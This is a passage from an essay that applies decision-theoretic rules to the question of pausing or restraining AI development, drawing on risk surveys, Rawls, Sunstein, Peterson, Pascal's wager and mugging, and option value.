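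It is also a mistake to assume the worst because nobody knows the probabilities. Tokson comes close to this when he recommends choosing the policy whose worst outcome is least bad, a rule that uses no probabilities. But he recommends it only when a technology poses a "nontrivial risk" of catastrophe. Without that condition, the rule would require us to prepare for any imaginable catastrophe, however unlikely. He cites expert opinion to show that AI meets the condition, so his conclusion depends on a rough probability as well as on uncertainty.

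### When the disagreement matters

If restraint prevents half of all catastrophes, as in the earlier case, and carries no serious risk of its own, the break-even probability is 0.2 percent when a catastrophe would be 1,000 times as bad as the delay, 2 percent when it would be 100 times as bad, and 20 percent when it would be ten times as bad. The table shows what four of the estimates imply, ignoring the differences between the disasters they describe.

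| Estimate | Threshold 0.2% | Threshold 2% | Threshold 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median superforecaster, 2022: 0.38% | Restrain | Proceed | Proceed |
| Median AI expert, 2022: 3% | Restrain | Restrain | Proceed |
| Median AI researcher, 2023: 5% | Restrain | Restrain | Proceed |
| Irving, 2026: 50% | Restrain | Restrain | Restrain |

Irving's estimate is more than a hundred times the median superforecaster's, but both are above the lowest threshold and so favour restraint. At the 2 percent threshold, the AI experts' estimate still favours restraint but the superforecasters' does not, and at 20 percent only Irving's does. The 2022 experts also disagreed among themselves. The middle half of their estimates, from 0.25 to 12 percent, lies entirely above the lowest threshold and below the highest, but includes estimates on both sides of the 2 percent threshold.

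How much the surveys matter therefore depends on whose losses we count. If we give full weight to future generations, the threshold can be so low that nearly every published estimate exceeds it. A ten-year medical setback could raise it to about 8 percent if we count only people alive today, as the earlier calculation showed. At that threshold, the 2023 survey's median of 5 percent favours proceeding, while its mean of 16.2 percent favours restraint.

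## Choosing by the worst case or the largest regret

People who distrust every estimate of AI risk still have to choose a policy, and decision theorists have proposed rules that use only the gains and losses. *Maximin*, which Tokson recommends for AI, means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. *Minimax regret* means working out how far each option falls short of the best one in each possible state of the world, then choosing the option whose largest shortfall is smallest.

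Suppose that proceeding with AI brings a gain of 100 if AI is safe and a loss of 1,000 if it is dangerous, while restraint brings nothing in either case.

| Option | AI is safe | AI is dangerous | Worst outcome | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed | +100 | −1,000 | −1,000 | 1,000 |
| Restrain | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

Maximin favours restraint, because its worst outcome is 0 and the worst outcome of proceeding is −1,000. To find the regrets, we compare each option with the best one in the same state. Proceeding when AI is dangerous (a miss) leaves us 1,000 worse off than restraint would have, and restraint when AI is safe (a false alarm) leaves us 100 worse off than proceeding would have. Minimax regret also favours restraint, because its largest regret is smaller.

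Neither calculation includes a probability, so both rules favour restraint even if the chance of danger is one in a billion. Expected value favours restraint only if the chance of danger is above about 9 percent, which is 100/(100 + 1,000) by the textbook break-even formula.

### Where the rules disagree

If safe AI were worth 2,000 instead of 100, maximin would still favour restraint, because the worst outcomes would not change. But restraint's largest regret would rise to 2,000, so minimax regret would favour proceeding. Manski (2026) notes in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* that people sometimes confuse the two rules, although they agree only in special cases. According to *Unifying ‘the’ Precautionary Principle?*, philosophers have proposed both rules as interpretations of the precautionary principle. Two people could therefore follow the principle and reach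 opposite conclusions about AI.

With two options and two states, minimax regret always picks the same option as maximizing expected value with a 50 percent chance of danger. Both favour restraint exactly when a miss would be worse than a false alarm. Someone who uses minimax regret therefore makes the same choices as someone who thinks danger is as likely as safety, though they can say they are only limiting how wrong they could be and are making no claim about the probabilities. Sunstein calls the practice of treating unknown probabilities as equal "essentially arbitrary".

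Minimax regret can also favour a mixture of options. Manski gives a formula for a health planner who can assign one treatment to some patients and another to the rest. With the figures in the table, the planner would let one person in eleven use AI, which reduces the largest regret from 100 to about 91. The formula assumes that one person's treatment doesn't affect anyone else, so it might suit a diagnostic tool that can harm only the patients it examines, but it makes no sense for AI that could kill everyone.

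Decision theorists agree that we should reject an option if another is at least as good in every state and better in some. That doesn't help here, since each option is better in one state. Manski thinks that in such cases we can call a choice reasonable but can't call it optimal. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (Dominitz and Manski, 2025) quotes the statistician Thomas Ferguson's remark that situations with a best rule are "rare and uninteresting". Anyone who applies maximin to AI therefore has to explain why it suits this problem.

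### Rawls's conditions

The best-known explanation comes from the philosopher John Rawls. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he used maximin to work out which principles people would choose for their society if they didn't know their own place in it. As Sunstein recounts, Rawls considered the rule plausible under three conditions:

- The chooser cannot assign probabilities to the outcomes, or is extremely unsure of them.
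- The chooser cares very little about gains beyond the minimum that maximin guarantees.
- The other options have outcomes that the chooser could hardly accept.

Rawls called maximin a rule of thumb for special circumstances, and thought the case for it was strongest when all three conditions hold to the highest degree.

Stephen Gardiner applied these conditions to environmental policy in *A core precautionary principle* (2006). Suppose option A will either pay you $100 or get you shot, and option B will either pay you $50 or get you a slap on the wrist. If you have no idea of the odds, B is the sensible choice, because an extra $50 isn't worth the chance of being shot. Under Gardiner's principle, society should take precautions against the worst case when Rawls's conditions hold and the threat is credible. Tokson similarly requires a nontrivial risk.

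Gardiner's principle requires a threat to be credible, but as Sunstein points out, we can dismiss a threat as unrealistic only if we know something about its probability. To use the principle, we must therefore know enough to say that the chance of catastrophe isn't trivial, but not enough to use that chance in a calculation.

Gardiner thought climate change and genetically modified crops both met his conditions. Sunstein says the crops example now looks "badly out of date", which suggests that people can be too quick to treat a threat as credible. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) disputes that the principle captures our intuitions even about the standard environmental cases, and argues that precautionary practices in navigation capture them better.

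### Whether AI meets the conditions

The threat from AI seems credible enough, since even the median superforecaster put the chance of extinction at about one in 260.

However, whether a threat passes the test can depend on how we group decisions. In *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh observes that each decision to develop or deploy a slightly more advanced system may add very little risk, even though the decisions together add a great deal. Suppose a regulator takes precautions only when the chance of catastrophe exceeds 1 percent, and each of 100 new models adds an independent 0.1 percent chance. No single model reaches the threshold, but the chance that at least one causes a catastrophe is about 9.5 percent. The precautionary principle does not specify whether to judge the models separately or together. A regulator who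 compares expected values largely avoids this problem by weighing each model's benefits against the risk it adds.

It is less clear that AI fully meets the condition that nobody can assign probabilities, though it comes close. Narayanan and Kapoor would say that nobody can assign them usefully. But anyone who cites the surveys to show that the threat is credible has at least a rough range, and could use it in the break-even formula. That range wouldn't settle the choice in the table, because the estimates compared at the end of the previous section run from 0.38 to 50 percent and the break-even point is 9 percent.

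People could hardly accept extinction, but they could accept some of the smaller disasters that the surveys count as catastrophic, such as a financial loss of $100 billion.

Caring little about the gains is the hardest condition to meet. By the earlier estimate, a ten-year medical setback could lead to up to 620 million deaths. Gardiner faced a similar problem with climate change, because cutting emissions is expensive, and he relied on the view that the world economy could manage the cost, especially compared with the possible damage. Sunstein finds it implausible that we should care so little even about the gains at stake in climate policy, since drastic cuts would make energy much more expensive and probably increase unemployment and poverty.

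A defender of restraint could follow Gardiner and argue that the losses from a pause are small compared with extinction. But if a loss counts as small whenever the catastrophe would be much larger, the condition requires only that a miss be far worse than a false alarm, and any sufficiently terrible threat would satisfy it.

Rawls's own condition is stricter, because the chooser must already be sure of a minimum that is good enough. A healthy person in a rich country might have that assurance, at least if restraint left today's AI available, but a patient with an incurable cancer does not, because restraint doesn't guarantee them an acceptable outcome.

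The condition is also much easier to meet for a short pause than for a permanent ban, especially for people who give full weight to future generations.

### Sunstein's four objections

Sunstein considers four objections to using maximin under Knightian uncertainty, in order of increasing strength. The first is that the argument is trivial, because we would pay $1 to remove an unknown chance of catastrophe without needing a theory. Sunstein thinks this objection has some force, because real disputes are rarely so easy. Eliminating the worst cases from AI, for instance, would also eliminate extraordinary gains in money, health and safety. Defenders of maximin could avoid triviality by applying the rule even when it requires large sacrifices, but he says that is not obviously right.

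Several economists objected that Rawls's maximin rule makes sense only for people with infinite risk aversion. Suppose one option offers a 99.9999 percent chance of great wealth and a tiny chance of a terrible outcome, while the other offers a 60 percent chance of a very bad outcome and a 40 percent chance of one slightly less bad than the terrible one. Maximin favours the second option because its worst outcome is less bad, which seems absurd. Sunstein rejects this objection because the example includes probabilities, and under Knightian uncertainty there are none.

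He accepts that it could work when experts can put limits on a probability. If they knew that the chance of danger in the table was between 0.02 and 0.05 percent, proceeding would have an expected value of more than 99, but maximin would still favour restraint.

Others, including the economist Milton Friedman, have denied that Knightian uncertainty exists, because people act as if they assigned a probability to every event, and we can infer these probabilities from their choices. Sunstein replies that we could also infer probabilities from how his two Labradors react to strangers and mysterious noises, but that wouldn't mean the dogs know the odds. This is a good reply to the claim that uncertainty doesn't exist, but it doesn't show that we should ignore our own judgments. An official who thinks a danger is one in a million has some reason to act on that guess, even if there is little evidence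 for it.

Sunstein considers the strongest objection to be that pure Knightian uncertainty is rare, since regulators can usually estimate a probability or at least a range. He largely concedes this, but answers that "exotic cases do arise" and that we are living with some of them. Elsewhere in the essay he names AI as a possible example.

In *Maximin*, Sunstein (2020) says that maximin is in general "a terrible idea for regulatory policy" because it is likely to reduce well-being. He lists four situations in which it is attractive, but in two of them conventional cost–benefit analysis may already recommend eliminating the worst case. The other two situations are Knightian uncertainty and "fat tails", meaning that very bad outcomes are more probable than merely bad ones.

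### Miracles and similar downsides

A technology may also offer a small or unknown chance of an enormous benefit, which Sunstein calls a "miracle". Precautions that remove the worst case may remove the miracle too, and maximin gives this loss no weight. If we changed the +100 in the table to +100 million, the rule would still favour restraint.

When two options have similar worst cases, Sunstein suggests choosing the one with the better upside. In his example, compared with banning a new technology, allowing it could bring net benefits of $2 billion a year or a net loss of $10 million. Maximin favours the ban, but a country that can easily absorb a $10 million loss might sensibly allow the technology. Minimax regret also favours allowing it, because a ban could mean losing the $2 billion in benefits.

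This reasoning suits many everyday uses of AI, such as software for scheduling hospital appointments. Nobody can recover from extinction, so the reasoning would apply to the most dangerous systems only if restraint could also lead to a comparable catastrophe.

Following maximin can also exhaust a budget. Sunstein imagines a society facing many possible catastrophes of unknown probability, along with hazards that are very bad but not catastrophic. If the society pays to eliminate even one of the possible catastrophes, it may have no money left to address an extremely bad hazard with a 90 percent chance of occurring.

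He concludes that maximin makes most sense when one option's worst case is much worse than the other's, their potential gains don't differ hugely, and following the rule doesn't mean giving up too much. Despite his doubts, he considers strong protective measures reasonable when the probability of a genuine catastrophe is unknown and waiting to learn more would be imprudent. His examples include AI. If we take too many precautions, he writes, "well, so be it". That is easier to accept when the precautions cost money than when they delay a cure for a dying person.

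### Peterson's impossibility result

The philosopher Martin Peterson raised a more basic problem in 2006, arguing that the precautionary principle cannot serve as a rule for choosing between actions because it contradicts other principles of rational choice. *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?* (Boyer-Kassem, 2017) sets out Peterson's most powerful theorem, in which a "fatal" outcome is one bad enough to call for precaution. The theorem shows that the following four premises cannot all be true.

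- **Precaution:** If one act is sufficiently more likely than another to have a fatal outcome, we should prefer the other, provided that the fatal outcomes are equally bad and not negligibly unlikely.
- **Trade-offs:** If a good non-fatal outcome becomes less likely and a worse non-fatal one more likely, some reduction in the chance of a fatal outcome exactly makes up for it.
- **Dominance:** If one act turns out at least as well as another in every state, we should not prefer the other.
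- **Ordering:** We can rank all the acts consistently.

An example that Boyer-Kassem adapts from Steel makes the conflict easier to see. Two plans have the same possible outcomes but different probabilities.

| Plan | +10 | +5 | −5 | −10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| B | 15% | 35% | 35% | 15% |

Both plans have an expected value of zero, so someone who trades off outcomes in the usual way will be indifferent between them. Suppose that only an outcome of −10 is fatal. Plan A is ten percentage points more likely to be fatal, and if that difference is large enough for the precaution premise to apply, we must prefer plan B, which contradicts the indifference.

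Boyer-Kassem replies that supporters of precaution would reject the trade-off premise, because their main idea is that some outcomes are so bad that no ordinary benefit can make up for them. He also notes that people may lack a common scale for comparing money, health and the environment. His reply is a fair defence against the charge of incoherence, but it commits supporters to giving up any ordinary benefit, however large, for a sufficient reduction in the chance of catastrophe.

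Boyer-Kassem also objects that the theorem requires a list of possible outcomes, whereas precaution may matter most when nobody can provide one. For example, the damage that CFCs did to the ozone layer came as a surprise.

Boyer-Kassem's remaining objection is that Peterson's precaution premise compares only the most likely fatal outcome of each act. He imagines a leaking nuclear power plant and two ways to repair it. To put numbers on his example, suppose that one method would kill the repair team in a single scenario with a 20 percent chance, and the other would kill them in any of five mutually exclusive scenarios with a 10 percent chance each. The second method is fatal half the time, but the premise implies choosing it because each of its fatal scenarios is less likely than the first method's. A regulator who considered each route to an AI catastrophe separately could make the same mistake.

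Peterson (2017) replied in *Yes, The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent* that he could answer every objection. In *The Precautionary Principle Has Not Been Shown to Be Incoherent*, Boyer-Kassem (2017) stood by the objections. Peterson does think the principle can guide beliefs. *The Precautionary Principle and Expert Disagreement* explains that he wants scientists to prefer false positives to false negatives and to consider the views of all experts. Scientists who did this might conclude sooner that AI is dangerous, but governments would still need another rule for deciding what to do about it.

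### Deep uncertainty and values that resist comparison

Defenders of the precautionary principle often say it is most needed when probabilities are very unclear or when nobody can compare the values at stake. Stewart (2025), in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, mentions slowing AI research as an example of such uncertainty, because it might help prevent extinction or might delay great improvements in millions of lives. Peterson's original theorem did not cover these cases, but Stewart proves similar results that do.

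A crude version of the principle treats two acts as equally acceptable if they are equally likely to cause a catastrophe. Suppose two policies each have a 1 percent chance of catastrophe, but one mostly risks extinction and the other mostly risks a disaster that kills a million people. The crude version gives no reason to prefer the second policy, which contradicts the idea that worse outcomes should be less likely.

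Stewart replaces Peterson's trade-off premise with a weaker one. He assumes only that, in at least one pair of options, the option sufficiently more likely to cause a catastrophe is still acceptable. The precaution premise forbids all such choices, so a single exception contradicts it. The weaker premise also answers Steel's objection that nobody can say exactly how much safety makes up for a given loss, because the two options no longer need to be equally good.

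Stewart then describes a method that other decision theorists had already studied, which uses both kinds of reasoning. We start with the range of probabilities that we can't rule out, and discard any option that doesn't have the highest expected value for at least one of those probabilities. From the remaining options, we choose the one whose lowest expected value across the range is highest. The table below applies this method to the gains and losses at the start of the section.

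| Possible chance of danger | Options that remain | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1% to 5% | Proceed | Proceed |
| 1% to 50% | Both | Restrain |
| 20% to 50% | Restrain | Restrain |

In the middle row, proceeding has an expected value of −450 if the chance of danger is 50 percent, so restraint is better, with an expected value of 0. Maximin and an alternative that Stewart attributes to Paul Bartha and colleagues would both favour restraint in every row. The alternative puts avoiding catastrophe first and considers expected value only afterwards.

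Stewart's order lets evidence of safety change the decision, which is an advantage, but the result depends heavily on who sets the range. Suppose everyone agrees on a range of 1 to 5 percent until one respected forecaster argues for 10 percent. Restraint is then no longer discarded, the lowest expected value of proceeding falls to −10, and the choice switches to restraint.

A person can also give extra weight to bad outcomes even when the probabilities are known. Lara Buchak discusses this in *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments*, and according to Stewart she considers it a better basis for precaution than uncertainty about the probabilities. For example, a cautious person might weight the good outcome by the square of its probability and give the bad outcome the remaining weight. At a 5 percent chance of danger, the weights are about 0.90 and 0.10 instead of 0.95 and 0.05.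 The break-even probability in the table falls from about 9 percent to about 4.7 percent, so the 2023 survey's median of 5 percent would favour restraint.

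## When the same reasoning supports both conclusions

In the two-state table, restraint could not cause a catastrophe, which is partly why maximin and minimax regret favoured it. If a pause could also end in disaster, the same rules might favour proceeding. Critics of precaution took this objection from a much older debate about whether to believe in God.

### Pascal's wager

In the seventeenth century, the mathematician Blaise Pascal argued that people who are unsure whether God exists should try to believe. If God exists, believers gain eternal happiness, and if not, they lose only some worldly pleasures. Hájek and Jackson, in *Pascalian Expectations and Explorations*, set out the wager as a table in which *a*, *b* and *c* are finite amounts.

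| Option | God exists (probability *p*) | God does not exist (probability 1 − *p*) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wager for God | ∞ | *a* | ∞ |
| Wager against God | *b* | *c* | Finite |

Infinity multiplied by any positive probability is still infinity, so Pascal's wager seems to work however unlikely God's existence is. Anyone who says that AI's chance of causing extinction only needs to be "above zero" relies on similar arithmetic.

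The arithmetic supports leaving the wager to chance as strongly as it supports wagering for God outright. If you wager only when a coin lands heads, your expected value is half of infinity, which is still infinity. The same is true if you wager only after winning a lottery with a million tickets. Treating extinction as an infinite loss causes the same problem. If a pause cut the chance of extinction from 50 percent to 1 percent, the expected loss would still be infinite, so the calculation would give no reason to prefer the pause.

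Hájek and Jackson point out that Pascal's wager does not need an infinite reward. Pascal has a finite number of readers, so one of them gives God's existence the smallest positive probability. A large enough finite reward makes the wager worth taking even for that reader. If that reader puts the chance at one in a trillion, the reward must be worth more than a trillion times what a believer gives up.

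Making the reward finite doesn't answer the *many-gods objection* that other gods might offer equally large rewards for doing the opposite. Franklin, in *Pascal's Wager and the Origins of Decision Theory*, recalls the philosopher Denis Diderot's remark that an imam could argue just as Pascal did. Turner and Hartzell (2004), in *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle*, describe a God who rewards people for following the evidence and punishes those who believe in order to avoid future harm. For all anyone knows, wagering on Pascal's God could be the disastrous choice.

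### Remedies that might be catastrophic

The philosopher Neil Manson turned this into an objection to precaution in 2002. As Turner and Hartzell explain, he found three parts in every version of the precautionary principle: a kind of damage, a standard of evidence that the activity might cause it, and a remedy. In the version he called the *catastrophe principle*, the damage is a catastrophe, and the mere possibility that an activity could cause it is enough to require the remedy.

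Manson objected that the remedy could conceivably be catastrophic too. Rendall (2017), in *Pascalian Wagering and Catastrophic Risk*, repeats Manson's example, in which cuts to greenhouse gas emissions cause a worldwide depression, militarists take power and nuclear war follows. This is unlikely, but the catastrophe principle requires only that it be possible, so the principle supports both cutting emissions and not cutting them.

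In *The Paralyzing Principle*, Sunstein (2002) objects more broadly to requiring regulators to act against every possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even when the evidence is speculative and the cost is high. He argues that this requirement would forbid every option, including doing nothing. A country that bans nuclear power will probably burn more coal, and one that demands long trials of new drugs will leave some patients without treatment.

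Even the cost of a regulation can be dangerous, because people with less money tend to be less healthy. Sunstein discusses a proposed US limit on arsenic in drinking water that would have cost over $200 million a year. The limit might have saved more than 100 lives a year, or as few as six. One careful study suggested that every $15 million of regulatory spending leads to one death. At that rate, the arsenic limit would cause about 13 deaths a year. An official who had to avoid any risk of death could neither adopt nor reject the limit.

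Sunstein thinks the principle seems useful only because people focus on some dangers and overlook others. They notice vivid and unfamiliar dangers, and they mind losing what they have more than missing a benefit. Someone who has just read about a rogue AI may forget the diseases that AI could cure, while someone with a dying relative may think mostly about those cures.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an objection that Sunstein is attacking a straw man, because most versions of the precautionary principle apply only to severe dangers, and the harms from regulating and from not regulating are seldom equal. This objection works well for arsenic but less well for AI, because people on both sides warn of catastrophe.

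### A third state

Suppose the table has a third state, in which AI is safe and would prevent a disaster such as an engineered pandemic. In that state, restraint brings a loss of 1,200, while proceeding still brings a gain of 100.

| Option | AI is safe | AI is dangerous | AI would prevent a disaster | Worst outcome | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed | +100 | −1,000 | +100 | −1,000 | 1,000 |
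| Restrain | 0 | 0 | −1,200 | −1,200 | 1,300 |

Maximin and minimax regret both switch to proceeding, even if the third state has only a one-in-a-trillion chance of occurring. If a supporter of restraint then adds a fourth state, in which AI causes a loss of 1,500 that restraint would avoid, both rules switch back. The recommendation therefore depends on which side imagines the larger loss.

Expected value is much less sensitive to such stories. Suppose the chance of danger is 20 percent and the chance of the third state is 0.1 percent. Proceeding has an expected value of 0.2 × −1,000 plus 0.8 × 100, or −120. Restraint has an expected value of 0.001 × −1,200, or −1.2, so it is still better by about 119. If the chance of danger stays at 20 percent, the decision changes only when the chance of the third state exceeds 10 percent.

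### Rival wagers need not be equally likely

The economist Martin Weitzman argued that a small chance of ten or twenty degrees of global warming might justifiably dominate climate policy. William Nordhaus replied that if we accepted such reasoning, we would be overwhelmed by anxiety about infinitely many infinitely bad outcomes. Rendall thinks we can sensibly act on a small chance of catastrophe, because the loss from human extinction would be enormous but finite, so probabilities still matter. He argues that either cutting emissions or increasing them might ruin the world, but increasing them is much more likely to.

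Rendall also argues that we shouldn't act only on the theory that seems most likely. Suppose you are 60 percent confident in an adviser who puts the yearly chance of your house burning down at 1 in 10,000, and 40 percent confident in another who puts it at 1 in 1,000. Extra insurance costs $200 a year and would be worth $500,000 to you after a fire. If you believed only the first adviser, the insurance would be worth $50 a year to you and you wouldn't buy it. Weighting both estimates by your confidence in them raises its expected value to $230 a year, so you should buy it.

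The same method applies to forecasts about AI. Someone who is 90 percent confident in the median superforecaster's 0.38 percent chance of extinction, and 10 percent confident in Irving's 50 percent, should put the chance at about 5 percent. But this person should also give some weight to people who think a pause would be disastrous.

Rendall uses these ideas to defend the philosopher Hans Jonas, who wrote that we should give "the prophecy of doom" more heed than "the prophecy of bliss". Rendall treats this as a rule of thumb for avoiding apocalyptic gambles altogether, because people who weighed each one separately might take some too lightly. Turner and Hartzell complain that Jonas never said how much more heed to give. With AI there is also a prophecy of doom about restraint, and Jonas's rule gives no way to choose between two such prophecies.

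Rendall would limit the rule to a few apocalyptic risks. His main examples are nuclear war and climate change, where scientists understand how emissions cause the damage. To add AI to the list, critics of AI need a comparably convincing account of how it would cause a catastrophe, such as MIRI's argument about how developers train it. Rendall accepts that new technology may make the list longer, and asks what we could reasonably do then except be extremely cautious.

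### Which threats are credible

Franklin would leave fanciful disasters out of the table, giving each a probability of zero until somebody finds a halfway reasonable argument for it. Courts convict people despite a remote possibility that they are innocent. Safety committees at nuclear power plants deal with the risks they know about, not the bare possibility that any precaution might cause some other catastrophe.

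That rules out vengeful gods, but probably not the third state. Pandemics happen, and it is at least somewhat reasonable to think that better AI could help stop one.

Turner and Hartzell see a problem with any threshold for how much evidence of harm the precautionary principle should require. With a low threshold, almost every activity counts as a threat, while a high one keeps the principle from applying when the science is uncertain, which is when people want to use it. Steel adds that a fixed threshold doesn't prevent contradictions, because the harm from a precaution may meet it too.

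A threshold can also make a decision depend on a tiny difference in probability. Suppose a regulator uses maximin but ignores any state with less than a 1 percent chance. The regulator restrains AI if the third state has a 0.9 percent chance and lets it proceed if the chance is 1.1 percent, even though the expected value of restraint is only 2.4 lower in the second case.

### Steel's two tests

One way to avoid contradictions is to judge a precaution only by the danger it addresses. The philosopher Per Sandin gives the example of antibiotics for surgical patients, which are a precaution against infection even though overusing them breeds resistant bacteria. Steel rejects this approach because there is no good reason to disregard a plausible and serious side effect. By the same reasoning, we can't call a pause precautionary just because it protects us from AI.

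Steel's own solution is that a precaution should be proportionate to the threat, which he breaks down into two tests:

- **Consistency:** The version of the precautionary principle that justifies a precaution must not also recommend against it.
- **Efficiency:** Among the precautions that pass the first test, we should prefer the less costly.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how Steel would apply them. We choose a safety target, then look for the weakest standard of evidence that gives consistent advice. In the three-state table, the target might be to avoid any loss of 1,000 or more. If possibility alone is enough evidence, the principle forbids both options. If we require a chance of at least 1 percent, only the danger from AI counts, so the principle permits restraint. Efficiency then favours a short pause over a permanent ban if both would meet the target.

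This procedure doesn't require exact probabilities. We need to know only that the evidence for one disaster is stronger than the evidence for the other, which makes the procedure useful when forecasters disagree as much as they do about AI. But it can recommend the option with the lower expected value. Suppose the third state had a 15 percent chance and danger still had a 20 percent chance. A standard between those figures would recommend restraint, although restraint would have an expected value of −180 and proceeding would have one of −120. I think Steel's tests are better for exposing a one-sided argument than for making a close decision.

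### Pascal's mugging

Expected value worked well for the third state because we gave that state a small probability and a loss of ordinary size. The method can give very bad answers when a tiny probability comes with an astronomical payoff.

In Bostrom's (2009) dialogue *Pascal's mugging*, a mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to repay him many times over. When Pascal refuses, the mugger claims to have magical powers. Pascal assigns a probability of 1 in 10 quadrillion to the mugger having these powers and keeping any promise, however extravagant. The money in the wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal, so the mugger promises him 1,000 quadrillion happy days. Pascal can therefore expect 100 happy days in exchange for one, and he hands over the wallet.

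Bostrom credits Yudkowsky with the name. According to the EA Forum, the mugger in Yudkowsky's original version threatens to kill an astronomical number of people unless the victim pays five dollars. Neither version involves infinite values, so solving the problems they create wouldn't help.

Pascal might say that larger promises deserve less belief. Early in the dialogue, he thinks the mugger is much less likely to repay 20,000 livres than 100. The mugger gets around this by asking how likely he is to keep *any* promise.

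Pascal could also borrow the many-gods objection and say that some other stranger might reward him for keeping his wallet. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, Balfour tests a similar reply with a mugging based on human extinction. A stranger in a pub tells a descendant of Pascal that a plague is coming, and that buying one more pint will pay the electricity bill of a brewery that is developing the vaccine. The descendant gives the plague a chance of one in a billion and the rest of the story one in a million, so the whole story has a one in a quadrillion chance of being true. If humanity could otherwise have ten quadrillion future lives, the pint saves ten lives in expectation. Even if humanity has a 99 percent chance of dying out early anyway, the pint saves a tenth of a life in expectation for £2.

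The stranger then warns Pascal that every choice he makes will be like this. Driving to one shop, for example, might cause a crash with a diplomat who is about to prevent a nuclear war. Pascal invents an equally silly story about the other shop and suggests that the two cancel out. The stranger answers that they probably won't cancel exactly, and that with so much at stake, the smallest difference is enough to decide the choice.

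Rendall's reply to the many-gods objection, that rival wagers need not be equally likely, therefore helps the mugger too. The two cases differ in their evidence. Climate scientists can explain why higher emissions are more dangerous than lower ones, but Pascal has no such reason to think one shop is more dangerous than the other. Rendall is reluctant to dismiss even far-fetched risks, and points out that the physicist Arthur Compton reasonably considered a chance of about three in a million that an atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere. But physicists could use theory to investigate that risk, and nobody has a theory for investigating the danger of the shops.

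### Several percent, or the size of the future

When critics dismiss the case for restraining AI as Pascalian, the usual reply is that the chance of extinction is too high for the label to apply. *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* makes this reply, although its author would guess that the chance is only about 1 percent. It contrasts such figures with a chance of one in a sextillion, at which we can't tell whether our estimates mean anything. We are also likely to pick options whose benefits we have overestimated, and the error tends to be larger for more speculative options.

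However, the author also says we should go ahead only with technologies that we are certain won't cause extinction. Manson's objection applies again, because nobody can be certain that a ban is safe either.

A commenter replied that the tiny probability in question is the chance that the future will contain septillions of people, and that a high chance of extinction makes that chance even smaller. The commenter agreed that a 10 percent risk of extinction deserves a lot of concern, but criticized people who say that even a minute reduction in the risk should outweigh almost everything else.

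The two kinds of argument can look alike because both concern extinction, but small errors affect them very differently. Suppose a pause would cut the chance of extinction from 5 percent to 4 percent. Counting only the eight billion people now alive, it would save 80 million lives in expectation, which we can compare with the deaths from delayed cures. If the pause also carried a 0.1 percent risk of killing everyone in some other way, the expected number of lives saved would fall to 72 million. The third state in the table had the same modest effect.

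Now suppose a pause would cut the risk by only one in a hundred million. That would save, on average, 80 of the people now alive, far too few to justify a long delay, though by Bostrom's arithmetic in "Astronomical Waste" it would still justify waiting ten years. But if the pause also had a one-in-fifty-million chance of causing extinction, it would do more harm than good. Nobody can estimate the effects of a pause that precisely, so a supporter of acceleration could also cite the size of the future to argue against a pause.

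The EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging* compares work on such causes to voting in an election, which few people would call a mugging. One vote is very unlikely to decide the result, but many votes together do. The comparison fits a researcher who contributes a little to a large reduction in risk, but not a case where everyone's combined work would reduce the risk by only one in a hundred million.

The commenter's point about the size of the future also greatly changes Bostrom's calculation. Rendall cites the Stern Review, a British government report on climate change, which put the chance of human extinction at 10 percent per century. If that risk never fell, humanity would last about 1,000 years on average, and a one-percentage-point cut in the risk from AI would be worth a delay of about ten years instead of ten million. But someone who thinks there is even a 1 percent chance that humanity will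 become safe enough to last a billion years would accept a delay of 100,000 years. The astronomical case for restraint therefore requires some reason to expect the danger to fall very far once humanity has survived AI.

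## Irreversible losses and the value of waiting

Most of the tables so far have treated the choice between restraint and proceeding as final. But a government that pauses AI this year can let it proceed next year, whereas nobody can undo a launch that kills everyone. The pause therefore has *option value*, the benefit of keeping a choice open until people know more.

The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher worked out this idea in 1974, and Claude Henry published a similar analysis the same year. A typical case was the choice between preserving wild land and developing it permanently. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives a simple two-period version in which a planner who preserves the land now can still develop it later, after learning how valuable each use would be.

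Suppose a dam will turn out to be worth either 30 more than the valley it floods or 20 less, with equal chances. Building it now also brings in 8 before anyone finds out which, so the expected value of building now is 8 plus 5, or 13. A planner who waits will build only if the news is good, so waiting is worth half of 30, or 15. An analyst who works only with averages would value waiting at 5 and build now, overlooking an option value of 10. Option value is never negative, because a planner can always ignore new information.

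If building now brought in 12 instead of 8, the planner should build at once, even though the dam would be just as permanent. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, argue that another economist confused option value with the net benefit of waiting, which can be negative. They also quote Arrow and Fisher's warning that an irreversible action may still be worth taking.

Sunstein turned the idea into a rule for regulators, the Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle. When a harm would be irreversible and regulators don't know how likely or how large it is, they should be willing to pay for the option of preventing it later. How much they should pay depends on what they expect to learn. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, lists an opportunity to gather new information, along with uncertainty and irreversibility, as a condition for such an option to have value.

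### What a wait is worth

In the earlier case, AI brings a gain of 100 if it is safe and a loss of 1,000 if it is dangerous. If the chance of danger is 5 percent, launching now has an expected value of 0.95 × 100 minus 0.05 × 1,000, or 45. The table compares this with waiting for tests of different quality, assuming that safe systems always pass.

| Policy | Result if AI is safe | Result if AI is dangerous | Expected value before the cost of waiting | Most that waiting is worth |
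|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch now | +100 | −1,000 | 45 | |
| Wait for a perfect test | +100 | 0 | 95 | 50 |
| Wait for a test that catches half of dangerous systems | +100 | 0 or −1,000, equally likely | 70 | 25 |
| Wait and learn nothing | +100 | −1,000 | 45 | 0 |

Waiting is worthwhile if the loss from delay is less than 50 for the perfect test, or less than 25 for the weaker one. It is never worthwhile if it yields no information, however bad the catastrophe would be. False alarms also make a test less valuable: if the weaker test wrongly flagged one in ten safe systems as dangerous, its value would fall from 25 to 15.5.

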